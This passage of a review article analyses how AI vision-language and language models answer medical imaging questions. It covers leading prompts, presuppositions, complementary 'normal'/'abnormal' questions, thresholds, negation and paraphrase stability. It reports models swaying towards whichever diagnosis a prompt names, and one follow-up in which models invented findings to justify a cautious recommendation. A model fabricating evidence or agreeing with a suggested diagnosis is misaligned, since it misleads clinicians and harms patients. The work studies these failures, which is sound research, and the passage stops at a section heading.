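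Under the leading prompt, GPT-4 Turbo almost always answered "yes". When a model can distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, most films score well above or well below its threshold, so a modest hint changes its answer only on borderline films. GPT-4 Turbo could barely distinguish the two groups, so anything that made a "pneumonia" answer more likely for one had much the same effect on the other. In signal detection terms, the criterion shifted a long way, and the model had little discrimination to lose.

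Li and Chong recommend validating models with neutral prompts to avoid overestimating them. That would prevent anyone from advertising a sensitivity of 0.99. But the model performed poorly with the neutral prompt, missing 82 of 100 pneumonias.

The AUROC of 0.35 under one prompt is hard to interpret. It means the model called healthy children ill about 30 percentage points more often than it did ill children. With 200 films, this is more than four standard errors below 0.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the abstract gives no other. The leading prompt differed clearly from the neutral one (p < 0.001), but the p-value for the clinically symptomatic prompt was 0.026, and a standard correction for the six possible pairs of prompts would require a value below about 0.008. The clinically symptomatic prompt also tests more than wording, because symptoms are information about the patient.

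Li and Chong do not appear to have published a full paper or repeated the test on newer models.

### Newer models

*Evaluating ChatGPT's Efficacy in Pediatric Pneumonia Detection From Chest X-Rays* compared GPT-4 Turbo with its successor, GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo had a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.78, while GPT-4o had 0.85 and 0.38. Accuracy rose only from 54% to 61%, but the share of films called pneumonia rose from about 26% to about 74%. Changing the model version shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" almost as much as Li and Chong's leading prompt did. A hospital that had tuned its wording to counteract GPT-4 Turbo's bias towards "no" would have had a bias towards "yes" after the upgrade. In 2025, *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level* reported that the models it tested still diagnosed pneumonia from children's chest X-rays no better than chance.

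Wang and colleagues tested a stronger model, ChatGPT-5, on 380 children's chest X-rays, half of them with pneumothorax, using three prompts. The first was "Whether pneumothorax is present". The second also told the model that it was an experienced pediatric radiologist, and the third added that it was working in an emergency department. Sensitivity stayed between 0.57 and 0.61 and specificity between 0.96 and 0.98, with no significant difference between prompts. Results also did not differ significantly when they repeated the first prompt after two days, and again two months later on ChatGPT-5.2.

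This is evidence that a competent model can be stable, but the prompts hardly tested it. All three named pneumothorax and none implied that it was there, so the results don't show how ChatGPT-5 would respond to "This film shows a pneumothorax, correct?" The emergency department prompt had the highest sensitivity, which Wang and colleagues think might reflect a slightly lower threshold, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

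Rewording a prompt can also have little effect because the model almost never reports the finding. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four prompt formats: a default, a bare question, a demand for a one-word answer, and a clinical persona. With the one-word prompt, HuatuoGPT, a medical model, found 79.2% of nodules and 69.4% of effusions, but only 6.2% of pneumothoraces. For nodules and effusions, false positives rose by about as much as sensitivity, so balanced accuracy hardly changed, a milder version of Li and Chong's result from a prompt that didn't hint at any disease. Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, never answered "yes" for any of 1,728 positive pneumothorax images in any format. The failure probably isn't inherent in the base model, because Lingshu, a medical model built on the same Qwen2.5-VL, found 67% of the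 same cases with the default prompt.

### Questions that take the answer for granted

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without stating. "Which lung is the pneumonia in?" presupposes that the patient has pneumonia. If the lungs are clear, "left" and "right" are both wrong, and a correct reply has to reject the question. "Is there pneumonia?" names the disease but allows the answer "no". "This is pneumonia, correct?" falls between the two, because "no" is a possible answer but contradicts the person asking.

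*PVFH-Bench* (2026) tests presuppositions on non-medical images by asking whether an object missing from the picture is to the left or right of one that is present, or looks larger or smaller than it. Under the marking instructions, a bare "yes" or "no" is wrong, and so is any answer that gives the missing object a location. A medical equivalent would be asking which side an effusion is on when the film shows none. An ordinary yes/no test would miss this kind of error.

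Kim and colleagues use "presuppose" more loosely, to include any question that names a candidate answer. The medical part of their benchmark, FramingQA, has 100 difficult case reports from medical journals, each with the true diagnosis and three plausible alternatives. A practising physician checked the answers and the wordings. In one case, a man in his mid-60s has palpitations, and ultrasound found a mobile strand of tissue near his aortic valve. One version of the question is "Is this Accessory Mitral Valve Tissue?", which names the correct diagnosis, and another is "Is this Papillary Fibroelastoma?", a type of tumour that can look similar. The benchmark has no images, so it can't show whether a suggestive question changes how a model uses a picture.

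It does show how much difference it makes to name an option. These are some of the multiple-choice results for questions that name an option and add nothing else:

| Model | Accuracy when the question names the right option | Accuracy when it names a wrong option | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.5% | 41.3% | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 |
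| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 |

Larger models in the same family were less suggestible. The gap between their scores when the question named the right option and when it named a wrong one was smaller, partly because they scored lower when it named the right one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, for example, agreed less with whatever option the question named. Medicine supplied 100 of the 500 multiple-choice cases, but Kim and colleagues do not give separate scores for it, so the table mostly reflects law and finance.

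The researchers also tested misleading evidence by selecting true facts from a case that favour a wrong answer. Accuracy was 67–85%, compared with 55–62% on neutral questions. It was probably higher because the templates pair the misleading evidence with a question that names the correct answer, although the paper describes that question as neutral. When the question named a wrong option, adding evidence for that option did not lower accuracy further for most models, and Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose from 47.7% to 51.9%. The option named in the question seems to have affected accuracy far more than the evidence did.

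On the yes/no questions, none of the nine models answered every version of even one case correctly. But each case has about 60 versions, and a single wrong answer is enough to fail it.

*This Treatment Works, Right?* studied presuppositions that patients might bring to a chatbot, again with text only. It gave eight models clinical trial abstracts with either a positive question, such as "Does X work for Y?", or a negative one, such as "Does X not work for Y?". Another language model judged whether each answer said that the treatment raised, lowered or did not change the outcome, or that the evidence was uncertain. Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for answers to a positive and a negative question.

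Most of the disagreement was therefore run-to-run variation, and the framing added about 4 percentage points. That figure may understate the effect. With two possible answers, the extra disagreement is the square of the shift in probability, so 4 points would correspond to a typical shift of about 20 points. This is only a rough guide here because there were four possible judgements. The baseline also repeated only the positive questions, so some of the gap may come from negative questions getting more variable answers, rather than from a shift in either direction.

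The most sensitive questions were "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?". The paper suggests that such questions leave the model to weigh the evidence by itself. Another possible reason is that both presuppose an answer, while "Does X work for Y?" does not.

The gap grew to nearly 8 points in longer conversations, where agreement was 78.4% at baseline and 70.7% with opposite framings. In the positive version, the user asks how effective the treatment is, mentions a friend's success and good reviews online, concludes that the treatment must be safe, and then thanks the model for recommending it. The last message presupposes a recommendation that the model may never have made. The gap generally widened as the conversation went on, except with GPT-5.1 and HuatuoGPT-o1 8B. Because the user also reports other people's opinions, the gap can't be attributed to presupposition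 alone.

### Describing a disease without saying it is there

A prompt can suggest a disease without asking about it or assuming it. Park and Park (2026), in *When Prompts Mislead*, tested FundusExpert-1B, a small open model for photographs of the retina. Their question was always whether the image was positive for haemorrhage (bleeding) or drusen (yellow deposits). In some runs they added one sentence, adapted from a medical reference text, about what one of the two looks like. Such a sentence contains no information about the patient. They used 50 images of each finding:

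| Added sentence | Drusen identified | Haemorrhages identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Describes drusen | 45 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Describes haemorrhage | 36 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

All four changes were towards the finding described in the prompt. They are small, one amounting to a single image, and the model was already poor at identifying haemorrhages.

An outright claim had a much larger effect. Park and Park drew a contour around the lesion, which raised accuracy across both findings from 58% to 75%. Adding a statement that the findings were suggestive of the correct diagnosis raised it to 85%. A statement favouring the wrong diagnosis lowered it to 46%, even though the contour still marked the lesion. Asking the model to describe the visible lesions step by step before answering reduced it to 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Park and Park describe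 the work as a case study of a single model, and a larger model might do better.

Describing a disease's signs in the prompt doesn't always make a model more likely to report it. McLaughlin and colleagues asked four models to answer in one word whether a chest X-ray showed pneumonia, with and without a list of signs to consider. Their accuracy and F1 figures imply that LLaVA, a general-purpose model, called 38 of the 100 images pneumonia without the list and 11 with it, while MedGemma's count rose from 22 to 28. A list of signs may sometimes work as a set of conditions that an image has to meet before the model reports the disease.

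### Instructions that set an expectation

Radiology prompts often include instructions such as "evaluate for pathological findings", which could make a model more likely to report an abnormality. Nelles, Abou Zeid and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Visual Large Language Models in Imaging Diagnostics*, suspect that this happened in their study. They tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 100 brain MRI examinations from patients with cancer. Half of the examinations showed a metastasis (a tumour that has spread from elsewhere). For each examination, the models received one slice in two types of MRI image, along with the patient's history and the referring doctor's question. The prompt asked for a radiology report and included the instruction "Indicate whether any pathological findings are visible."

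Both models reported a lesion in all 50 scans that had one. They also reported one in nearly every scan that didn't, with a specificity of 8% for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude. Their accuracy was 54% and 52%, respectively.

Although GPT-4o's sensitivity was perfect, some of the lesions it reported were probably not the ones in the scans. It named the correct side of the brain in only 31 of the 50 scans with a metastasis, when guessing would get about 25. It reported a false lesion in 46 of the 50 clear scans, but added extra lesions in only 6 of the 50 scans that already had one. It seems to report about one lesion per patient, largely regardless of the image. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it included a request for "the size of the lesion", in the singular, if there were any findings.

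But Nelles and colleagues used only one prompt, so the effect of the instruction is a hypothesis. The history is at least as plausible a cause, because it listed a cancer known to spread to the brain for every patient. That justifies more suspicion, but it hardly justifies reporting a lesion in 96 or 98 scans out of 100. The models also received very little of each scan. To separate the two main explanations, researchers would have to run the same scans with and without the history, and with and without the instruction to look for pathology. Nelles and colleagues call for tests of more neutral prompts and of images without text.

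*Directing Generalist Vision-Language Models to Interpret Medical Images Across Populations*, an earlier study from 2024, did vary the prompts. It tested GPT-4 with Vision and Gemini Pro Vision on skin lesions, chest X-rays and tissue samples. The trade-off between sensitivity and specificity varied with the prompting strategy, the model and the type of image, so a wording that makes a model more cautious about skin lesions may not do the same for chest X-rays. Better prompts also improved accuracy somewhat. The best balanced accuracy for Gemini, the stronger model, was 0.67 on skin lesions, 0.75 on chest X-rays and 0.81 on tissue samples.

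*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* has the most direct evidence on the effect of expectations. Half of its 200 images show rare anatomy, such as an extra finger or two kidneys fused into one, and the other half show the usual version. Telling models to keep in mind that the image might contain rare cases raised accuracy on the unusual images by 4 to 14 percentage points in seven of eight models and lowered it by 6 points in the other. When the researchers gave models a false expectation of unusual anatomy, the models began to fail on the ordinary images instead, so the instruction that helps with rare anatomy also risks causing errors for patients with ordinary anatomy.

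The models were also poor at identifying what was unusual. When the researchers asked whether anything in the picture was atypical, the models answered yes for most of the unusual images and most of the ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at naming the actual abnormality, but did so in only 34.1% of the unusual images it flagged. Some of the ordinary images may have contained other abnormalities, so some of the "yes" answers for them may have been correct.

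In a small follow-up, the researchers asked three models what a doctor should do next, instead of asking what the picture showed. The models did much better on the unusual images than on the ordinary ones, the reverse of the main result. They mostly picked the more cautious option, which was right for unusual anatomy and wrong for ordinary anatomy. In several cases they invented findings to justify it.

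## Do questions about disease and about its absence get matching answers?

If a model looking at a chest X-ray gives 70% for "Is there pneumonia?" and 60% for "Is there no pneumonia?", the answers add up to 130% instead of 100%, a complement gap of +0.30. Whatever the right probability is, at least one of the answers is off by at least 15 percentage points.

Someone who trusted both probabilities would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the patient has pneumonia, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer would spend $1.30 to collect $1. In a hospital, software that acts on any probability above 50% would flag this film if the designer had asked about pneumonia, but clear it if the designer had asked about the absence of pneumonia.

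The opposite of "normal" is "abnormal", not "pneumonia". A film with clear lungs and a broken rib, for example, is abnormal but doesn't show pneumonia. A model can therefore coherently give 20% to pneumonia, 50% to a normal film and 30% to everything else. The probabilities for pneumonia and a normal film contradict each other only if they add up to more than 100%. Some test sets blur this distinction. McLaughlin and colleagues took their pneumonia-free films from those labeled "No Finding", so every film in their test either showed pneumonia or was normal, but the models had no access to that information.

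### Direct measurements, from text

No study appears to have published a VLM's complement gap on medical images. The direct measurements come from language models reading text.

Zhu and Griffiths asked four language models, including GPT-4, for the probabilities of weather and political events, alone and in combination. One of their checks was that P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) should equal zero. The models' answers, like people's, missed zero by more when an identity added more terms than it subtracted. Zhu and Griffiths attribute this to every judgement landing too close to 50%. That would make the sum above too high, but P(A) and P(not A) would still add up to 100%, because a pull that turns 90% into 70% also turns 10% into 30%. They never asked for a plain "not A", so a model could fail their checks even if its answers for A and "not A" add up to 100%.

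*Latent Coherence* tested seven frontier models for this kind of consistency in October 2026 and found that their probabilities for complementary possibilities nearly always summed to about 1. For example, it asked separately how likely a news source was to be careful and how likely it was to be careless. Across all such checks, the median departure from 1 was 0.02 or less for every model. The failures occurred when a model had to infer a hidden variable and then reason through it. Even then, the probabilities that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reached by two different routes differed by no more than 2 percentage points on average. These models wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving a number.

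Models that answer straight away do worse. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran the complement test itself on 160 texts, 60 of them medical abstracts. Each text had three possible labels. For each label, they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs of questions. They tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, and Jev, a closed model that returns a probability instead of text.

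| Model and method | Mean gap | Mean absolute gap | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first-word probabilities | −0.264 | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probabilities | +0.054 | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Jev | +0.054 | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |

Qwen leaned strongly towards "no" when the researchers read the probabilities of its first word, and slightly towards "yes" when it wrote out a probability. So the sign of a model's gap depends on how researchers obtain the probability.

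The word "not" doesn't seem to be the main cause of the mismatch. Since exactly one of three labels applies, a coherent model must give "not X" an average probability of two thirds across the three labels. Qwen's first-word probabilities fell short of that by 0.169. When Li and colleagues avoided the negation by asking whether the label was "either Y or Z", the shortfall grew to 0.232. On one label, the model gave an average of 11% to the statement and 42% to its negation, leaving almost half the probability unaccounted for. Some of this may be ordinary sensitivity to wording, because the study had no harmless paraphrases for comparison, and the probabilities for "not X" and "either Y or Z", which are equivalent here, differed by 0.106 on average.

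The problem persists when questions include an image. In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) asked eight VLMs 670 questions about whether two things in everyday photographs were the same. Changing "same" to "different" should reverse every answer, but 31.4% of answers did not change. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) describes a related failure in image questions, where models give two merged options less probability than they gave one of them alone.

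### Hints of the same problem in medical images

Wienholt and colleagues unintentionally ran something close to the complement test. They asked MedGemma-27B whether each lesion in a collection of skin photographs showed features of "a benign skin lesion" and, separately, of "a malignant skin lesion". The AUROC was 0.835 for the first question and 0.492 for the second.

Ranking lesions from most to least benign is the same as ranking them from least to most malignant. If the model's malignancy score were 1 minus its benign score, the two AUROCs would be nearly equal. They could differ somewhat because a few lesions were labeled "indeterminate" and because a lesion can show both benign and malignant features. But neither reason seems enough to explain why the model ranked the lesions well when asked whether they were benign and no better than chance when asked whether they were malignant. A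 clinic that asked only about malignancy would conclude that the model was useless on these photographs.

The other collections show less. On a second set of skin photographs, the figures were 0.610 and 0.573. On retinal photographs, all labelled "glaucoma" or "normal", they were 0.522 and 0.467, which are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing and so provide little evidence about whether the model's answers are coherent. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so none of these figures measures the size of a complement gap.

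Nam and colleagues tested a different kind of coherence, whether a model's answer about a mammogram matches its explanation. They asked four open VLMs for a category, a confidence from 0 to 100 for every option, and a one-sentence explanation. One task used BI-RADS, the standard 0-to-6 scale that doctors use to decide what to do next. The category and the explanation usually agreed, but mostly because both were wrong. Among the explanations that the researchers' program could read, both were wrong in 56% of cases for MedGemma-4B, the best of the four, and 92% for Qwen2-VL-7B. None of the four beat the 59.4% accuracy of always naming the most common category.

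In one example from the study, the correct BI-RADS category was 0, which calls for more imaging. InternVL3-8B chose 0 but explained that the breast looked normal, which is category 1. MedGemma gave the same explanation and chose category 1. An accuracy score would mark InternVL3-8B right and MedGemma wrong, although only MedGemma's choice matched its explanation. MedGemma's confidence scores were no help either, because it gave its chosen category about 95 out of 100 even without a real mammogram to look at. The prompt stated that the models' scores need not add up to 100, so the study can't be used to measure a complement gap.

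### "Is this image normal?" and "Is this image abnormal?"

McLaughlin and colleagues did ask two complementary questions, but they recorded answers, not probabilities. They compared two general-purpose models, LLaVA and Gemma 3 4B, with medical models built from them or on the same design, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma 4B. The four tasks, with 100 images each, were identifying brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma in skin photographs and invasive cancer in breast tissue.

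Two of the six wordings asked whether the image was normal or abnormal. A third asked whether it contained the disease, and a fourth added a list of signs to look for. The last two were multiple-choice questions offering "Pneumonia" and "No Pneumonia", or the equivalent for the other tasks, in either order. Every wording was tested with and without the instruction "Answer in one word", which produced 19,200 answers in total.

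Brain tumours were the easiest task. With one-word answers, MedGemma averaged an F1 of 83 across the wordings, compared with 70 for Gemma, 66 for LLaVA and 25 for LLaVA-Med. Most results on melanoma and breast tissue were close to chance. On pneumonia, MedGemma answered correctly for 56 of the 100 films under its worst wording and 76 under its best.

Those scores hide what the models actually answered, but the published figures are enough to work most of it out. GPT-5.1 sorted the replies, and its instructions treat any reply that means pneumonia or abnormality as positive. A "no" to "Is this image normal?" therefore counts as a positive call. If a model never refuses:

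F1 = 2 × correct positive calls / (2 × correct positive calls + wrong answers)

LLaVA's scores imply that it called 45 of 100 films abnormal when asked "Is this image normal?" but only 4 when asked "Is this image abnormal?" For the first question, it had 55 right answers, 45 wrong ones and an F1 of 53. That fits only 25 diseased films correctly called abnormal, since 50 / (50 + 45) is 0.526. The other 30 right answers must be for healthy films, so it called the remaining 20 healthy films abnormal. For the second question, it had 50 right answers, 50 wrong ones and an F1 of 7, which fits only two films correctly called abnormal and two wrongly called abnormal.

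The following counts, from the same arithmetic, show how many of 100 chest films each model called diseased, with the correct calls in brackets. Gemma refused too often to give a full set.

| Wording, with a one-word answer | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this image normal? (answer "no") | 45 (25) | 100 (50) | 46 or 48 (33 or 34) |
| Is this image abnormal? | 4 (2) | 100 (50) | 44 (31) |
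| Does this image contain pneumonia? | 38 (26) | 100 (50) | 22 (22) |
| The same, with a list of signs | 11 (8) | 100 (50) | 28 (27) |
| A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia | 0 | 0 | 6 (6) |
| A) No Pneumonia B) Pneumonia | 66 or 68 (38 or 39) | 0 | 25 (25) |

LLaVA called 45 films not normal but only 4 abnormal. At least 41 films were therefore neither normal nor abnormal, according to its answers.

LLaVA-Med looks better on this pair only because it labeled every film abnormal on both questions. On the multiple-choice questions, it reversed its diagnosis of every patient, choosing "No Pneumonia" for all 100 films whichever option came first.

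Even the agreement between "normal" and "abnormal" depended on the one-word instruction. Without it, LLaVA-Med still called all 100 films not normal, but called only 6 abnormal, so it called 94 neither. With the instruction, it made the opposite error on breast tissue, calling about half of the images normal and at least 96 abnormal, so it called at least 45 both.

MedGemma gave nearly matching totals, calling 46 or 48 films not normal and 44 abnormal. The published totals don't show whether these were the same films. MedGemma found pneumonia in only 22, which is consistent with its other answers because an abnormal film need not show pneumonia.

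In the melanoma task, the healthy examples were benign moles, which are arguably not normal skin, but the scoring treats "abnormal" as if it meant "malignant". MedGemma called all 100 images not normal and 99 abnormal, which gave it scores of 50% and 49%. When the question was about malignant cancer, it answered "yes" for 65 or 67 images. The low scores on the other two wordings therefore reflect the scoring more than the model's coherence.

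A multiple-choice question that offers the finding and its absence as options stops a model from choosing both, but the order of the options can still determine the answer. MedGemma and LLaVA both seem to favour the second option. MedGemma found 6 pneumonias when "Pneumonia" came first and 25 when it came second, with no false alarms either time. LLaVA reported pneumonia on none of the films when it came first and on about two thirds when it came second.

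Dropping the one-word instruction also made the models refuse more often. Averaged over all tasks and wordings, refusals rose from 1% to 38% for MedGemma and from 0% to 72% for LLaVA. When MedGemma could answer freely whether a film showed pneumonia, it gave no usable answer for any of the 100 films.

McLaughlin and colleagues then avoided the yes/no question by having the VLM describe the image and GPT-5.1 make a diagnosis from the description alone. MedGemma's F1 on pneumonia rose from 59 to 64, and Gemma's on skin cancer rose by 23 points, but results on breast tissue stayed near chance. The yes/no format therefore understated what the models could detect, though usually not by much. All four models are small and some are old, so the exact counts may not carry over to newer ones. The contradictions don't depend on which 100 films the researchers picked, because they used the same films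 for every wording.

### A good ranking with the wrong answers

A model can also fail to match its answers because its threshold is in a different place for each question. That is why MedGemma-27B recognised none of the normal films at the default threshold, although it ranked them well. Wienholt and colleagues set a better threshold for each label by choosing the value that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on 234 separate films. They then applied it to the 668 test films:

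| Statement about the film | Sensitivity and specificity at 0.5 | Chosen threshold | Sensitivity and specificity at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows no finding | 0.000 and 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.945 and 0.696 |
| Shows pleural effusion | 0.700 and 0.900 | 0.072 | 0.850 and 0.792 |
| Shows support devices | 0.994 and 0.108 | 0.899 | 0.740 and 0.819 |

At the default threshold, the model reported support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, in nearly every film, including about 89% of the films that had none.

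Someone who asked MedGemma these questions in turn could get the answers that a healthy film is not normal and that it shows no effusion, no pneumonia and none of the other diseases on the list. Each answer makes sense alone, but together they conflict because the thresholds for the questions don't match. The model's underlying scores may still be good.

Uncommon findings should have low thresholds even when a model is unbiased, so the low thresholds that Wienholt and colleagues found for most labels aren't enough to show the bias towards "no" that they infer. For a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity is the share of films that have the finding. If 10% of films show an effusion, for example, the best threshold by this rule is 0.10.

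The threshold of 0.005 for "no finding" is too low for that explanation. A sensitivity of 0.945 requires at least 55 normal films, or 8% of the test set, so a calibrated model's threshold would have been at least 0.08. The model does lean towards "no" here, although this may be partly because the prompt told it to answer "no" whenever the film was indeterminate.

Asking the model to write down a probability worked less well. Averaged over the 14 chest labels, the AUROC was 0.743 for written probabilities and 0.819 for the rescaled "yes" and "no" probabilities. The written ones did worse on all six image collections, significantly so on five. Li and colleagues found the reverse for coherence, where Qwen's written probabilities had less than half the average gap of its first-word ones. The two results are compatible. A model that answers 0.95 or 0.05 to nearly everything will often have a complement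 gap of zero, because those numbers add up to 1, but it can barely rank one patient above another. Those two values made up 70% of Qwen's written answers.

Choosing thresholds requires access to the model's word probabilities, which closed models often don't provide. It also requires labelled images for every finding, and Wienholt and colleagues had to leave out fractures because the 234 films contained none. A threshold chosen for one wording may not work for another, since a different question may shift all the scores.

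### Do models lean towards whatever the question names?

Models' answers to complementary questions don't fit a simple tendency to agree with the prompt, even though leading prompts usually push answers towards the disease they name. LLaVA mostly answered "no" to "abnormal", but it also answered "no" to "normal" almost half the time. MedGemma-27B denied "no finding" every time and affirmed "support devices" nearly every time.

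In the test by Lotfinia and colleagues, LLaVA-Med said "yes" every time it answered, which makes it the best candidate for a model that just agrees. But in McLaughlin and colleagues' pneumonia test, it answered "no" to "Is this image normal?" for every film, so there it leaned towards disease rather than towards "yes".

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested directly for acquiescence, the tendency of people in surveys to agree with any statement, using five language models and legal texts. Braun asked each question neutrally, as a choice between options A and B ("Valid" or "Void"), and then in yes/no forms such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, all five models answered "no" to the plain yes/no question 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen B. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.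 Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whatever it implies.

The published counts don't support the last part. To show that the lean persists when "no" means the opposite, Braun compares the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of B answers to the neutral one. But "no, I don't disagree" means A. Llama 3.1 8B chose A for 2,915 of the 3,394 English texts, so consistent answers would have included about as many "no" answers to the "disagree" question. It gave only 1,390. Braun counts this as a 190% rise from the 479 times the model chose B, but it is a large fall from the 2,915 times it chose A.

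"Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" are close to complementary, so the counts also give a complement gap, using the share of "yes" answers in place of probabilities:

| Model (English texts) | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
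| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

On this pair, four of the five models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o hardly leans either way. The rise in "no" answers to the plain question may still reflect a lean towards "no", but it could also come from the neutral version. That version listed A first for that comparison, so a model that favours the first option would choose A too often and then seem more negative when the options were removed.

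Models in general don't seem to lean towards either "yes" or "no". The lean varies with the model, the finding and the way the researcher collects the answer. This is compatible with the effect of leading prompts, because a hint changes the rate of "yes" from its starting level, whatever that is. In Li and Chong's test, for example, GPT-4 Turbo looked biased towards "no" under the neutral prompt and towards "yes" under the leading one.

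Results from multiple-choice questions can be just as hard to interpret. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, varied how often the options included "no pathology seen". MedGemma and Lingshu, another medical model, became less accurate as this option appeared more often. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models assume disease is present. Yet it also describes the option as a distractor, or wrong answer. If accuracy fell because the models chose that wrong answer, they were leaning towards "normal".

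### Is the trouble with the word "no"?

Earlier image-text models had a specific weakness with negation. Models of the CLIP family have one encoder for images and another for sentences, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. The model doesn't write anything. It measures how similar an image's numbers are to a sentence's. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes how CheXzero used this to diagnose chest X-rays without any training on disease labels, by comparing each film with a positive and a negative prompt for every disease. With s₊ for the film's similarity to "pneumonia" and s₋ for its similarity to "no pneumonia", the usual calculation is:

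p(pneumonia) = e^s₊ / (e^s₊ + e^s₋)

If the two similarities, after scaling, are 2.0 and 1.6, the probability of pneumonia is 0.60 and the probability of its absence is 0.40. The formula makes the two probabilities add up to 1 for any film. Comparing the two prompts also cancels anything that raises both similarities equally, such as a tendency for the model to give higher scores to any prompt containing the word "pneumonia".

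But the formula doesn't ensure that the model can tell a finding from its absence. *CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that NegBench, a 2025 test of negation on photographs, videos and medical images, found that CLIP-like models can give a statement and its negation almost the same numbers. When that happens, the two similarities are almost equal and every film gets a probability near 0.5, but the complement gap is still zero.

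Fang and colleagues tested whether models that write their answers have a similar problem. They took chest X-rays with a known finding and asked which of three findings was present. The options were the finding itself, its negation and another finding, for example "Consolidation", "No consolidation" and "Atelectasis". There were 235 such questions:

| Model | Correct | Chose the negation of the visible finding |
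|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 31% | 153 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 153 |
| MedGemma-27B | 52% | 105 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 25 |

LLaVA-Med never chose the negation. Asking models to reason step by step reduced these errors, but on several tests about absent findings it produced more contradictions.

The paper calls this an attraction to the negated option, and notes that the models could often pick the right finding when all the options were positive. A simpler explanation fits as well. To pick consolidation from a list of three findings, a model only has to rank it first, but to choose "Consolidation" over "No consolidation", it has to score it above a threshold. A model that ranks findings well but has a high threshold, as MedGemma-27B did for several findings in Wienholt and colleagues' tests, would do well on the first task and badly on the second even if it understood the word "no".

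Fang and colleagues also wrote a rule that replaces "No consolidation" with "Consolidation" whenever the question asks what is present. It raised MedGemma-4B's accuracy to 96.6%. But the finding was visible in all 235 cases, so the replacement could never be wrong. On a film without the finding, the same rule would change a correct answer to a false positive.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask about absence without using a negative word, for instance by asking whether the lungs are clear. A model that has trouble with "no" should do better on such a question, while a model with a high threshold for reporting disease should answer much as before. *NAST* (2026) provides materials for a similar test, pairing chest X-ray questions that contain explicit negation with versions that replace the negated phrases. Two radiologists reviewed them. Ordinary paraphrase tests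 are unlikely to separate the explanations because they may leave out negation, as PSF-Med largely does.

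## Do rewordings that keep the meaning change the answer?

Models change their answers when a question is paraphrased, usually for 5% to 20% of pairs of wordings. Paraphrases should be easy for a model, because they don't negate the question or suggest an answer.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers in two ways. If the model is unstable, some answers switch from "no" to "yes" and others from "yes" to "no", unpredictably. If it has a consistent lean, one kind of wording regularly makes a particular answer more common. A hospital that knows about a lean can allow for it. Instability is harder to deal with because, even if everyone uses the same wording, the answers on borderline films still depend on which wording they happened to choose.

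### How researchers built PSF-Med

PSF-Med, a benchmark by Sadanandan and Behzadan, has 26,850 questions about 9,785 chest X-rays, along with 92,856 paraphrases of those questions. The X-rays come from three public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (3,266 questions), PadChest from Valencia, Spain (14,935), and VinDr-CXR from Hanoi, Vietnam (8,649). About four in five questions ask whether a finding is present, and most of the others ask where it is.

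GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases by swapping in synonyms, rearranging the sentence, using negation, or making the question broader, narrower or more specific. GPT-5-mini then removed those that could change the correct answer, leaving an average of 3.5 per question. Sadanandan and Behzadan also describe a rule that excludes pairs such as "Is there X?" and "Can X be ruled out?", because answering "yes" to one and "no" to the other is consistent.

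The 14 April 2026 version of their paper reports no systematic review by doctors. The University of New Haven group saillab, which maintains the benchmark's public leaderboard, has since referred to a clinician audit of 1,200 pairs, but the leaderboard does not give the results. The most useful result would be the share of flipped pairs that the clinicians judged not to be paraphrases.

These are three of the published flips, all by MedGemma-4B on Boston films:

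| Original question | Answer | Paraphrase | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there pleural effusion? | Yes | Does the image demonstrate fluid in the pleural space? | No |
| Can you see cardiomegaly? | Yes | Is there evidence of an enlarged cardiac silhouette? | No |
| Is the lung hyperinflated? | No | Does this chest X-ray show signs of hyperinflation? | Yes |

The two effusion questions mean the same thing, so the different answers are hard to justify. The two heart questions aren't quite equivalent, because fluid around the heart can also enlarge its outline on the film. But an enlarged heart has an enlarged outline, so answering "yes" about the heart and then "no" about its outline is still a contradiction.

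### The paper's flip rates

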